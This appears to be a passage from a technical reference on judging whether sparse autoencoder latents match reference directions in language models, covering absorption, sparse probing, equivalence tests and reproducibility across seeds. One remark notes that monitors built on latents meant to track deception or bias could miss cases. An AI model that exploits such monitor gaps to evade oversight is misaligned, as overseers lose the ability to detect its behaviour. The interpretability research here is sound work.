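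$$\cos\!\left(h^{(l)}, r\right) = \cos\!\left(h^{(l)}_{-v}, r\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\left(h^{(l)}, v\right) = \cos\!\left(h^{(l)}_{-r}, v\right).$$

In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other is present in any of those layers. Real directions satisfy this only approximately. Wollschläger and colleagues penalized violations and found several nearly independent directions that still influenced refusal. Removing them together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests they act through at least partly separate mechanisms.

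Removing $v$ shortens the activation, which raises its cosine with $r$ even if the component along $r$ stays the same. For the activation $(3, 4)$, the cosine with the second axis is 0.8, and removing the first coordinate raises it to 1. The effect is usually much smaller because a single direction usually makes up a small part of the activation. If the component along $v$ is 10% of the activation's length, removing it raises the other cosines by only about 0.5%. Recording the projection $r \cdot h^{(l)}$ alongside the cosine avoids the problem.

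The same measurement can help interpret a latent that has the same effect as a reference direction but a low cosine with it. We ablate the latent at the SAE's layer and measure the strength of the reference concept in later layers. We recompute the reference direction for each layer because the coordinates may change meaning between layers. If the concept becomes weaker, the latent probably feeds into it. For example, a latent for exclamation marks might help a later layer detect enthusiasm. Removing it would then have some of the same effects as removing an enthusiasm direction, although the latent represents only punctuation. If the concept stays equally strong, the latent and the reference probably affect the output through different pathways.

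## Check whether several latents together make the match

Sometimes an SAE reconstructs a reference direction well, but no single latent matches it. The concept may then be divided among several latents, and it makes sense to test them as a group. But a large enough group can approximate any direction, so the result depends on how many latents we allow and how we choose them.

### Feature splitting and absorption

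Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents divide one concept among them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in *A is for Absorption* when they tested whether SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B track the first letter of a word. In one SAE, two latents aligned with the probe for "starts with L", one firing on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on those that start with a capital "L". A classifier using both was noticeably better than one using only the best latent. For the letter N, adding a second latent made almost no difference.

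Splitting like this does little harm, because both latents are easy to find and describe. Absorption, where a more specific latent fires in place of the general one, is harder to notice because the general latent still seems to track the concept and its exceptions look arbitrary.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four features, all at right angles to one another. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. They trained an SAE with four latents on inputs that were each the sum of the features present. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each feature.

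They then allowed feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 was present, just as the word "short" always starts with S. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 still fired at the right times, but its decoder direction was now a mixture of both features' directions. The latents for features 2 and 3 did not change.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Let $v_P$ be the direction of the parent (feature 0) and $v_C$ the direction of the child (feature 1), both of length 1. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

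$$e_P = v_P - \delta v_C, \quad d_P = v_P, \qquad e_C = v_C, \quad d_C = v_C + \delta v_P .$$

If only the parent is present, its latent has an activation of 1 and the child's latent is silent, so the reconstruction is exact. If both are present, the parent's latent has an activation of $1 - \delta$ and the child's has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,v_P + (v_C + \delta v_P) = v_P + v_C,$$

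which is again exact. The reconstruction loss therefore doesn't depend on $\delta$, but the average total activation does:

$$q_P + q_{PC}\,(2 - \delta),$$

where $q_P$ is the probability of the parent alone and $q_{PC}$ the probability of both. In the toy model these are 0.20 and 0.05, so the total falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. An SAE that pays a penalty for total activation does best at $\delta = 1$.

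In this proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer as it absorbs the parent. Many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, so the child's activation must rise to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead. Absorption still lowers the total, but by less, from 0.30 to about 0.27. With a penalty on the number of active latents, only full absorption lowers the penalty, because both latents fire at any smaller $\delta$.

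Absorption also makes the parent latent's encoder and decoder point in different directions. At full absorption, the decoder still points exactly along $v_P$, but the encoder has a cosine of only 0.71 with it. If the latent had to stay inactive for ten different children, each occurring separately, the encoder's cosine would fall to $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$. A reference direction that matches the decoder much better than the encoder is therefore a reason to look for absorption, although the encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons.

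The general latent does not always turn off completely. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of feature 0 vary, its latent often fired weakly when feature 1 was present, with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1 in one example. When they let feature 1 occur without feature 0 in 5% of cases, the activation was 0.67. To find this partial absorption, we have to compare how strongly a latent fires on different kinds of positive example.

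A sparsity penalty can also remove the specific latents and keep only the general one. Suppose $k$ children of the same parent are present at once, such as several kinds of fruit, and each has its own component of length $\alpha$. Representing them with $k$ latents costs $k\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per active latent. A single shared latent costs $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

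$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

*HiPACE* derives this boundary and also calls the result absorption, although here the parent absorbs its children. An SAE with a latent for fruit but none for apples may therefore have been trained with too strong a penalty, so the missing latent does not show that the model lacks a direction for apples.

### The "starts with S" latent

Chanin and colleagues' main example comes from an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, but it does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

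| Test | Latent 6510 | Latent 1085 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder's cosine with the "starts with S" probe | About 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Fires on | Most words starting with S | Variants of "short" |
| F1 for "starts with S" | 0.81 | Near zero, as it detects one word |
| Ablation on the token "short" | No effect, as it is silent | Large effect |
| The same ablation without the probe component | Not applicable | No significant effect |

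A latent's contribution to the probe's score is its cosine with the probe times its activation. Latent 6510 is the obvious match by cosine, at 0.6. Latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12, which is not far above the chance level for this many latents, so it would not stand out in a search. But Chanin and colleagues put its activation on "short" at about five times that of latent 6510, presumably measured on words where 6510 does fire. The two contributions are then about equal, since $0.12 \times 5 = 0.6 \times 1$.

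A comparison of activations would reveal the problem only if it included enough of the words that latent 6510 misses. An F1 of 0.81 is also easy to overrate. If every firing were correct, recall would be 68%, so the latent would miss almost a third of the words that start with S.

Ablating latent 6510 on "short" changes nothing, but the model still appears to use the first-letter direction for this word, through latent 1085. Chanin and colleagues measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 changed this difference far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085's decoder and repeated the ablation, it no longer had a significant effect. The removed component made up only $0.12^2$, or 1.4%, of the decoder's squared length. The rest of the decoder direction apparently doesn't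 matter for naming the first letter, though it may matter for the meaning of "short".

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. A case counted only if none of the main latents activated, the probe was correct, and one other latent had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. This misses partial absorption and absorption by several latents together, so the true rates are probably higher. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first-letter information to a later token.

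### How to test a group of latents

Sparse probing with a growing number of latents is a practical way to look for a group:

1. Decide on the largest group that would count as a match, such as five latents, before looking at the results.
2. On one part of the labelled data, rank the latents by how useful they are in combination. Chanin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on all latents with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and ranked latents by the size of their remaining weights.
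3. Train a new classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. Stop when another latent no longer helps much on data not used for training. Chanin and colleagues required F1 to rise by more than 0.03.
4. Fix the latents and their weights, and test them on new examples, including some from other sources.
5. Repeat the whole search with shuffled labels and with a dictionary of random directions, allowing the same number of latents.

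If the group passes the classifier test, we can apply the other tests to it. For the angle test, we add up the group's terms in the earlier sum for the difference in means $\delta$ and compare the result with $\delta$. For the intervention test, we ablate the whole group at once. This also removes everything else in the latents' decoder directions, as it did with the sixteen latents in the truth-probe experiment, so we should repeat the ablation, removing only the latents' components along the reference direction.

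Sparse probing is good at finding splits but likely to miss absorption. If two latents each detect a different half of a concept without false alarms, combining them raises F1 from 0.67 to 1. But if a general latent has perfect precision and a recall of 68%, adding a latent for one word that makes up 0.1% of the positive examples raises F1 by only about 0.0007. Under the rule in step 3, we would never add that latent, even if hundreds like it together covered every word the general latent misses. When a group's score stops improving well below the probe's, we should look at the examples the group still misses and find out which latents supply the reference direction on those examples.

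When a concept is split across several latents, it counts as present if any of them fires, so each added latent can raise recall. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that detect a concept only when all their latents fire at once. Adding a latent to such a group can remove false alarms but can't raise recall. For example, a latent for animals and a latent for the letter L might together pick out "lion" and "lynx", although neither detects animals starting with L by itself.

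Zhang and colleagues prove when latents in a basic SAE with a threshold of zero can separate a concept's examples from all other examples. A single latent can do this only if a flat boundary separates the two sets. Several latents can do it together if no other example lies inside the smallest convex region that contains the concept's examples. The proofs show that suitable latents could exist, but they don't show that training would find them.

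### Why the group needs a size limit

Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and a typical SAE for it has at least 16,384 latents. If the decoder directions span the space, some combination of at most 2,304 of them equals any reference direction exactly, even a random one. The claim that "some combination of latents gives the truth direction" is therefore almost uninformative without a limit on the number of latents.

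Much smaller groups can also match a reference direction surprisingly well by chance. Among 16,384 random directions, if either sign counts, the best one has a cosine of about 0.09 with an arbitrary reference, the best five combined reach about 0.18, and the best 32 combined reach nearly 0.4. As with single latents, these figures are too low a standard for real dictionaries.

Classifiers have the same problem. With 100 labelled examples, a classifier using 99 latents can usually fit any labels, even random ones, unless many of the latents are silent or redundant on those examples. The number of possible groups also grows very quickly with group size. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 134 million pairs and about $10^{19}$ groups of five. Limiting the group to five latents therefore doesn't prevent overfitting if we choose the group and test it on the same data.

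Some recent evaluations fix the number of latents in advance. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for instance, uses the best one or five latents on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for language models. But even good results from a small group may show little about what the SAE has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder directions stay at or near their random starting values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts.

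Some of these restricted SAEs could still learn a good deal. In one version, each decoder direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so up to 36% of its squared length could come from training. Even so, the result means a good sparse-probing score is weak evidence of a match unless a random dictionary does clearly worse on the same concept.

### Swapping names in GPT-2 small

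A test that limits both the number of latents and the size of the change can distinguish learned dictionaries from random ones. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) develops such a test for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The paper describes each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first.

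For each value of an attribute, they computed a supervised direction by subtracting the overall mean activation from the mean activation on sentences with that value. To change the expected answer from Mary to Mike, they swapped one direction for another:

$$h' = h - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Mike}} .$$

They made such edits in several attention heads at once, then compared the model's next word with the one it chose when they copied in the activations from a real sentence about Mike. The two words matched more than 80% of the time. For the repeated name, this agreement is weak evidence, because the model often gave the same answer without any edit.

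An SAE might have several latents for the name Mary, each active in different sentences, so Makelov and colleagues didn't require one latent per name. For each sentence, they searched for the changes that would bring the activation as close as possible to the target. They could remove active latents and add latents from the target sentence, up to a fixed total number of changes.

In SAEs trained on these sentences, 2, 4 or 6 changes were enough to edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the expected answer. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes for a clear effect. The web-text SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on the task sentences with random, frozen decoder directions, and those frozen-decoder SAEs did much worse than ordinary task-trained SAEs. Unlike the sparse-probing scores above, this test distinguished a learned dictionary from a random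 one.

Counting changes is not enough, because one latent can contain a whole sentence's worth of information. In an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of the three attributes, swapping one latent for another would change any attribute perfectly. But it would also replace everything else the activation represents about the sentence. Makelov and colleagues therefore measured how much of the reconstruction an edit removed, giving each latent the weight

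$$\frac{(f_i d_i)\cdot(\hat h - b)}{\lVert \hat h - b\rVert^2}.$$

These weights add up to 1. The edits with general SAEs often removed latents with a total weight close to 1, so they replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. Such edits are poor evidence that the SAE had separate latents for the attribute.

The results were much better with newer SAE designs. In the 2025 version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda tested Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents. Both designs came close to the supervised directions with only two changes, the same number as in a supervised edit. The TopK SAEs did especially well, even with only three active latents per activation.

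However, the newer SAEs were still trained on the task's own template sentences. They did best when the search could choose different latents for every edit, and less well when the researchers chose latents by their F1 for the attribute. In follow-up experiments posted online, the Gated SAEs were better at editing than the older SAEs but had somewhat lower cosine similarities with the supervised directions. An SAE can therefore support precise edits without having one latent that always represents "Mary".

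A group of latents does not always divide a concept into meaningful parts. In the 2024 version, the task-trained SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two values, among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small and mostly separate set of sentences with no obvious common meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model whose activations formed two random clusters. An SAE with many randomly placed latents could reach a lower loss than one with exactly one latent per cluster. The training objective can therefore cause splitting even when the concept has no natural subdivisions.

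### Concepts that lie on a curve

Some concepts take more than one direction to represent. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose the days are evenly spaced and the SAE has one latent pointing at each. The difference in means between weekend days and weekdays then points midway between Saturday and Sunday. The Saturday latent misses every Sunday, even though it has a high cosine of 0.90 with this direction. Using the Saturday and Sunday latents together catches both days, and the sum of their directions aligns with the difference in means.

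In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such curved arrangements, or manifolds, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts including days, years, colours and temperatures. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would span the space that contains the curve, and the same latents would fire for every value of the concept. Alternatively, each latent could cover only a short stretch of the curve.

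They trained five kinds of SAE and measured how much of each curve a growing group of latents could reconstruct. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions in the curve's space. The SAEs mixed the two strategies, with many latents covering overlapping parts of the same curve. On the curve representing calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the year's last digit, and so fired every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

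Such groups can be hard to find with the measures used for single latents. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperatures and tried to sort them back into their groups. Neither decoder cosine nor the correlation of activations separated the groups clearly. Measuring how often one latent fires when another does worked better, as did fitting a model of which latents tend to fire together or exclude one another. Latents for different parts of a curve may rarely fire on the same token, so a low correlation between them doesn't mean they belong to different concepts. The test used only nine latents, and Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround because many latents also respond to things outside their group.

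### Latents built from smaller features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting can occur at some SAE sizes and disappear at larger ones. In their theory, a model's representations consist of basic features, or atoms, and a small SAE combines correlated atoms into one latent. An SAE with room for only one latent about pets learns roughly "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

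They tested this with SAEs of different sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They followed the latent closest to the general concept "starts with a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which this latent fired.

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
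| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent became much worse in the medium SAE and recovered in the largest one, which also had separate latents for the two-letter beginnings. In the medium SAE, the "ab" latent's decoder was about 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the general "a" direction, similar to the case of latent 1085 and the letter S.

This seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues' finding that wider SAEs have more absorption. One difference is that Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew. When they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the general latent no longer disappeared. This fits the explanation that the sparsity penalty causes absorption. If an SAE can use a fixed number of latents and doesn't need them all, firing the general latent alongside the specific one adds no penalty.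 Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in TopK SAEs, but those may have had too few active latents. Embeddings of whole texts may also differ from the activations inside a language model, so it is unclear whether larger SAEs with more active latents would prevent absorption there.

Peng and colleagues also dispute that curved concepts need a different theory. They found small sets of latents that recover curves for dates and colours, and argue that correlations between ordinary features can produce these shapes. Bhalla and colleagues think the whole curve should be the basic unit. Both views are reasons to test latents as a group when checking a match. But Peng and colleagues' results are also a reason to try an SAE with more latents, and more of them active, before concluding that no single latent matches.

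### What to conclude from a group

It is reasonable to conclude that the dictionary contains the concept if a group of latents within the agreed limit detects the concept on new data, clearly beats a random dictionary, and has an effect through its component along the reference direction. The report should name every latent in the group and give its weight, and should not call the latent with the highest cosine the direction. A monitor built on latent 6510 would miss "short", and Chanin and colleagues warn that latents meant to track bias or deception could have similar gaps.

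When absorption is heavy, there may be no small group of latents that passes, even though the dictionary contains the concept. We can then add up every latent's contribution to the probe's score and check which latents contribute most on the positive examples. If these are mostly latents for particular cases of the concept, such as individual words starting with S, and ablating their components along the probe changes the relevant output, the dictionary contains the concept spread across those latents. If the contributions come from many unrelated latents, the SAE has only preserved the direction in its reconstruction, which a random dictionary with enough latents could also do. The same caution applies when only a probe trained on all the latents succeeds, as with the strands in the protein model.

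## Set a standard and reach a verdict

A researcher who runs enough tests on a latent will usually find one it passes. To guard against this, the protocol below has the researcher state the claim before running any tests and reach a verdict only after finishing them. The protocol is this reference's own proposal, and it combines tests that researchers have mostly used separately.

1. Write down the claim before looking at any results: which meaning of "match", on what kind of text, and for what use. Fix the thresholds at the same time, and the largest number of latents if a group may count.
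2. Compute the reference direction and choose the latent on one dataset. Make the reported comparisons on another, preferably from a different source.
3. Compute a second reference direction for the same concept from independent examples. Its agreement with the first is the ceiling for each measure.
4. Find the null for each measure with shuffled labels, unrelated concepts and unrelated latents.
5. Report the latent's score on each measure beside the null and the ceiling, with a confidence interval.
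6. Remove and add the latent and the reference with matched interventions. Compare the effects on several outputs, on average and input by input.
7. Run the residual test, which checks what is left of each after removing the other.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 with SAEs trained from other random seeds and with other numbers of latents.
9. Give the verdict that the evidence supports, and report the failed tests with it.

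A cosine of 0.7 means little without steps 3 and 4. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, refusal directions from small random samples had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the full data, so a latent at 0.7 would fall far short. If two references agreed at only 0.72, the same latent would be almost as close to the reference as another reference is. (The ceiling is not a strict limit. An SAE sees far more text than a labelled dataset contains, so a good latent can have less noise than the second reference and score slightly higher.)

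*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) is an example of fixing the rules in advance. Li compared latents from SAEs trained with different seeds on the same layer of an image model. Li set the main tolerance and two of the three controls before measuring the main settings, tuned a prediction rule on a separate setting, and labeled every later analysis as post hoc.

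Step 6 requires several outputs because two reasonable ones can lead to opposite conclusions. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, added a difference-in-means direction for sycophancy to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At one strength, the model became less likely to judge a steered transcript sycophantic. The drop was about half the normal gap between honest and sycophantic transcripts. At the same strength, another model's sycophancy rating of Llama's own replies rose from 1.1 to 9.7 out of 10, while the replies' coherence fell from 8.6 to 2.9. Someone who measured only Llama's judgement would have concluded that the direction had the opposite of its intended effect.

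### Finding no difference is not finding sameness

Suppose removing a reference direction for urgency makes the model stop advising immediate action in reply to 18 of 100 messages, and removing a candidate latent does so for 12 of the same 100. Eight replies change in both cases, ten change only when the reference direction is removed, and four change only when the latent is removed. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, gives a p-value of 0.18. Many papers would report "no significant difference" and treat the two as equivalent.

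But the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about $-12$ points to 0, so the latent's effect could be anywhere from a third of the reference's to equal to it. If finding no significant difference counted as a match, a smaller experiment would have been even more likely to report one.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain, we first choose a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. We then try to reject two hypotheses: that the true gap is above the margin, and that it is below minus the margin. If we can reject both at the 5% level, the two effects are equivalent for our purposes. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap to fall inside the margin. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on one side.)

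Suppose we set the margin at 3 points and repeat the experiment with 700 messages. Removing the reference again changes behaviour by 18 points. Removing the latent changes it by 12 points, with an interval of 10 to 14. The latent fails, because its interval would have to lie between 15 and 21 to pass. This calculation treats the 18 as exact, but it is also an estimate, so it is better to compute the gap message by message. If the two ablations disagree as often as before, the interval for the gap is $-8.3$ to $-3.7$, which is still outside the margin.

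Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, distinguishes four possible outcomes. With a margin of 3 points, they could look like this:

| 90% interval for the gap, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | Equivalent |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | Detectably different, but by too little to matter, so still equivalent |
| −8.3 to −3.7 | Different, and not shown to be equivalent |
| −12 to 0 | Undetermined, so more data are needed |

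A narrow margin requires a lot of data. If the two ablations disagree on 10% of messages and their true effects are equal, we need about 950 messages for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 3 points, by Lakens's approximation. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

There is no general rule for how wide the margin should be. Tomek and colleagues recommend basing it on what would change a conclusion or a decision. They give the example of drug regulation, where two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their measured values lies between 0.80 and 1.25. By that rule, the latent's effect would have to lie between 14.4 and 22.5 points, and the latent would fail again.

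When there is no practical basis for a margin, the gap between the effects of two independent references is a better guide than the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably detect, which Lakens suggests using. A latent need not agree with a reference more closely than another reference does. Lakens's rule is a poor one for claims that a latent matches a reference, because with the 100 messages above it would give a margin of about 11 points, more than half of the reference's effect.

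### Equal averages can hide different effects

Two ablations could each change 18% of replies without changing any of the same ones. Li used a stricter measure that compares the effects input by input. For a latent and a reference direction, let $\delta_i(x)$ be the change in the model's outputs on input $x$ when we remove the latent, and $\delta_u(x)$ the change when we remove the reference. The output error is

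$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum_x \lVert \delta_i(x) - \delta_u(x) \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert \delta_u(x) \rVert^2}.$$

Li accepted a match if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. A latent whose effects are exactly half the reference's scores 0.25 and just passes. A latent whose effects have the same overall size as the reference's passes only if the cosine between the two sets of effects is at least 0.875.

Running the later layers for every ablation is expensive, so Li also calculated the error at the SAE's own layer. The two ablations subtract $f_i d_i$ and $(u \cdot h)\,u$ there, and for directions of length 1 the error becomes

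$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between their activations over all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the overall size of the latent's activations to that of the projections. Whatever the value of $r$, the error is at least $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so it can be 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A latent whose decoder cosine and activation cosine are both 0.9 fails because their product is 0.81.

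For pairs of latents, the error at the SAE's layer predicted the result of the full test well. It was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of Li's three main settings. But one pair had an error of 0.178 at the SAE's layer and 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images. The error at the SAE's layer takes less compute to measure and is useful for narrowing down candidates, but the final comparison still needs the model's outputs.

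### The residual test

The urgency latent has two thirds of the reference's effect. To find out where the rest comes from, we remove the latent's contribution, giving $h' = h - f_i d_i$, and keep the reference direction $u$ unchanged. We then check whether the score $u \cdot h'$ still separates the labelled examples, and whether removing the remaining component along $u$ still changes the output.

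| Reference still predicts | Reference still acts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | On these data, the latent accounts for what the reference detects and does. |
| Yes | No | The latent contains the part that affects this output. The rest of the reference tracks the concept without affecting the output. |
| No | Yes | The rest of the reference affects the output without tracking the concept. For example, it might make "True" more likely for every statement. |
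| Yes | Yes | The latent is at most part of the reference. Other latents or the reconstruction error supply the rest. |

A "no" in this table also needs an equivalence test, because a small experiment could easily miss what remains.

Next, we reverse the test by removing the reference direction and running the encoder again. We check whether the latent still separates the examples and whether ablating it still has an effect. When removing the direction, we should set the component along it to its average rather than zero, since zero could push the latent below its threshold. We should also check the encoder's score before the threshold is applied.

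If neither the latent nor the reference has anything left after the tests, they account for each other. If only the reference has something left, the latent is narrower than the reference. If only the latent has something left, it contains something the reference lacks. If both have something left, they overlap only partly or not at all.

One-sided matches also occur between latents. Suvorikova and colleagues compared two SAEs by dividing each latent's share of the total squared activation among the latents of the other SAE. One latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" had 98.75% of its share assigned to a similar latent in the other SAE, but that amount made up only 54.76% of the similar latent's own share. A single similarity score would not have shown this difference.

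If a new probe trained on the edited activations succeeds, we should not count that as evidence against a match. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates why. Suppose a model stores the same yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and a probe reads the first number. Removing that direction leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second number.

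The same thing happened in Jiang's small models, which tracked properties such as whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed a probe's direction, a newly trained probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000 in one case and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. Jiang removed the probe's weight vector, which is a filter, so removing a difference in means might leave less of the concept behind. A new probe's success, though, shows only that the layer still contains the concept somewhere.

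A latent or reference that "does not act" on its own may still carry one copy of something the model needs. On two of Jiang's tasks, removing one probe direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then removed one direction after another until a new probe did no better than chance or 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions were gone. In nine of ten cases, the models lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance, but they lost at most 3.9% when Jiang removed random subspaces of the same size.

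### Repeat the search with other seeds and sizes

A match in one SAE might depend on the random seed used to train it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents recurred in a second SAE. In SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% did.

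The matching rule was fairly strict. It paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. Some of these had clear, accurate descriptions, so a latent that makes sense to a reader may still be missing from another SAE.

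Other studies find more agreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of other runs, where a match required only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The studies differ in model, SAE size and matching rule, so no single difference explains the gap between 30% and 75%, though Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as SAEs grew larger and rose with longer training.

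Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing latents that almost never recurred changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many latents that almost always recurred. Yet the latents that almost never recurred occupied much the same subspace in different runs. If a matching latent doesn't recur, we should therefore test whether a small group of latents in the other SAEs matches the direction.

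Latents from different seeds can have high cosines and still have different effects. In each of three settings, Li paired 640 latents with their closest counterparts in four other SAEs, again one to one. A pair passed if removing the counterpart reproduced the original latent's effect with an output error of at most 0.25. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li used SAEs with random decoder directions or shuffled the pairs. In the 12% setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed. Across the three settings, 50, 211 and 368 of the 640 latents passed with all four counterparts.

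For a claim about a reference direction, we should repeat the whole search in each SAE instead of looking for counterparts of the first latent. The reference doesn't change, so we only need to check whether each SAE contains a latent that passes. Five successes in five SAEs are encouraging but still compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, so the report should give the count.

We should also include SAEs of at least two sizes, because a concept with one latent in a small SAE may have several in a larger one. Agreement between SAEs from the same published collection may not be independent evidence. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so agreement between them may partly reflect the shared seed.

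### Graded verdicts

The four meanings of "match" lead to four verdicts. Each needs its own evidence and allows its own wording.

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Wording it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | The cosine has the right sign, lies within the margin of the ceiling, and exceeds the cosines with rival concepts and with shuffled labels. | "The latent's decoder direction is close to our reference direction." |
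| Co-active | The correlation on new text lies within the margin of the ceiling, with equal firing rates and with likely confounders controlled. | "The latent and the reference respond to the same text in this collection." |
| Equally accurate | The gap in accuracy lies inside the margin on data from another source, and a text-only classifier does clearly worse. | "The latent classifies these datasets as well as the reference." |
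| Interchangeable in effect | The reference has a clear effect, and the gaps lie inside the margin on every output named in advance, on average and input by input. | "Removing or adding either one has the same effect on these outputs." |

A latent can meet a later one of these four standards without meeting every earlier one. For example, it can be interchangeable in effect without being aligned, because later layers may treat two different directions alike. But to have the same effect on each input, it usually has to be co-active. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that if the later layers respond linearly, the effects of removing two latents cannot be more similar than their activations are. Real layers are not linear, so this is only approximately true in practice.

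Interchangeable effects also don't show that the latent represents the concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from steering experiments that behaviour alone can't tie a meaning to one direction. A claim that an SAE "rediscovered" a direction needs all four verdicts, a residual test with nothing left over on either side, and a latent that passes in most of the other SAEs.

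### One latent from start to finish

We apply the protocol to the urgency latent, using invented numbers. The claim, fixed in advance, is that the latent matches a difference-in-means direction for urgency on all four counts. The margins are 0.05 for cosines and correlations and 3 points for accuracy and effects. The output error may be at most 0.25. We choose the latent on customer-service messages and test it on messages from a neighbourhood forum.

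| Measure | Null | Latent (90% interval) | Second reference | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine with the reference | 0.34 | 0.91 (0.88 to 0.93) | 0.90 | At least 0.85 | Pass |
| Correlation at equal firing rates | 0.08 | 0.82 (0.80 to 0.84) | 0.84 | At least 0.79 | Pass |
| Accuracy minus the reference's, in points | −29 | −1 (−2.2 to 0.2) | 0 | −3 to 3 | Pass |
| Removal: effect on the model's judgement of urgency, minus the reference's | −24 | −1 (−2.3 to 0.3) | 0 | −3 to 3 | Pass |
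| Removal: effect on advice to act immediately, minus the reference's | −17 | −6 (−8.3 to −3.7) | −1 | −3 to 3 | Fail |
| Output error | 0.98 | 0.42 (0.38 to 0.46) | 0.16 | At most 0.25 | Fail |

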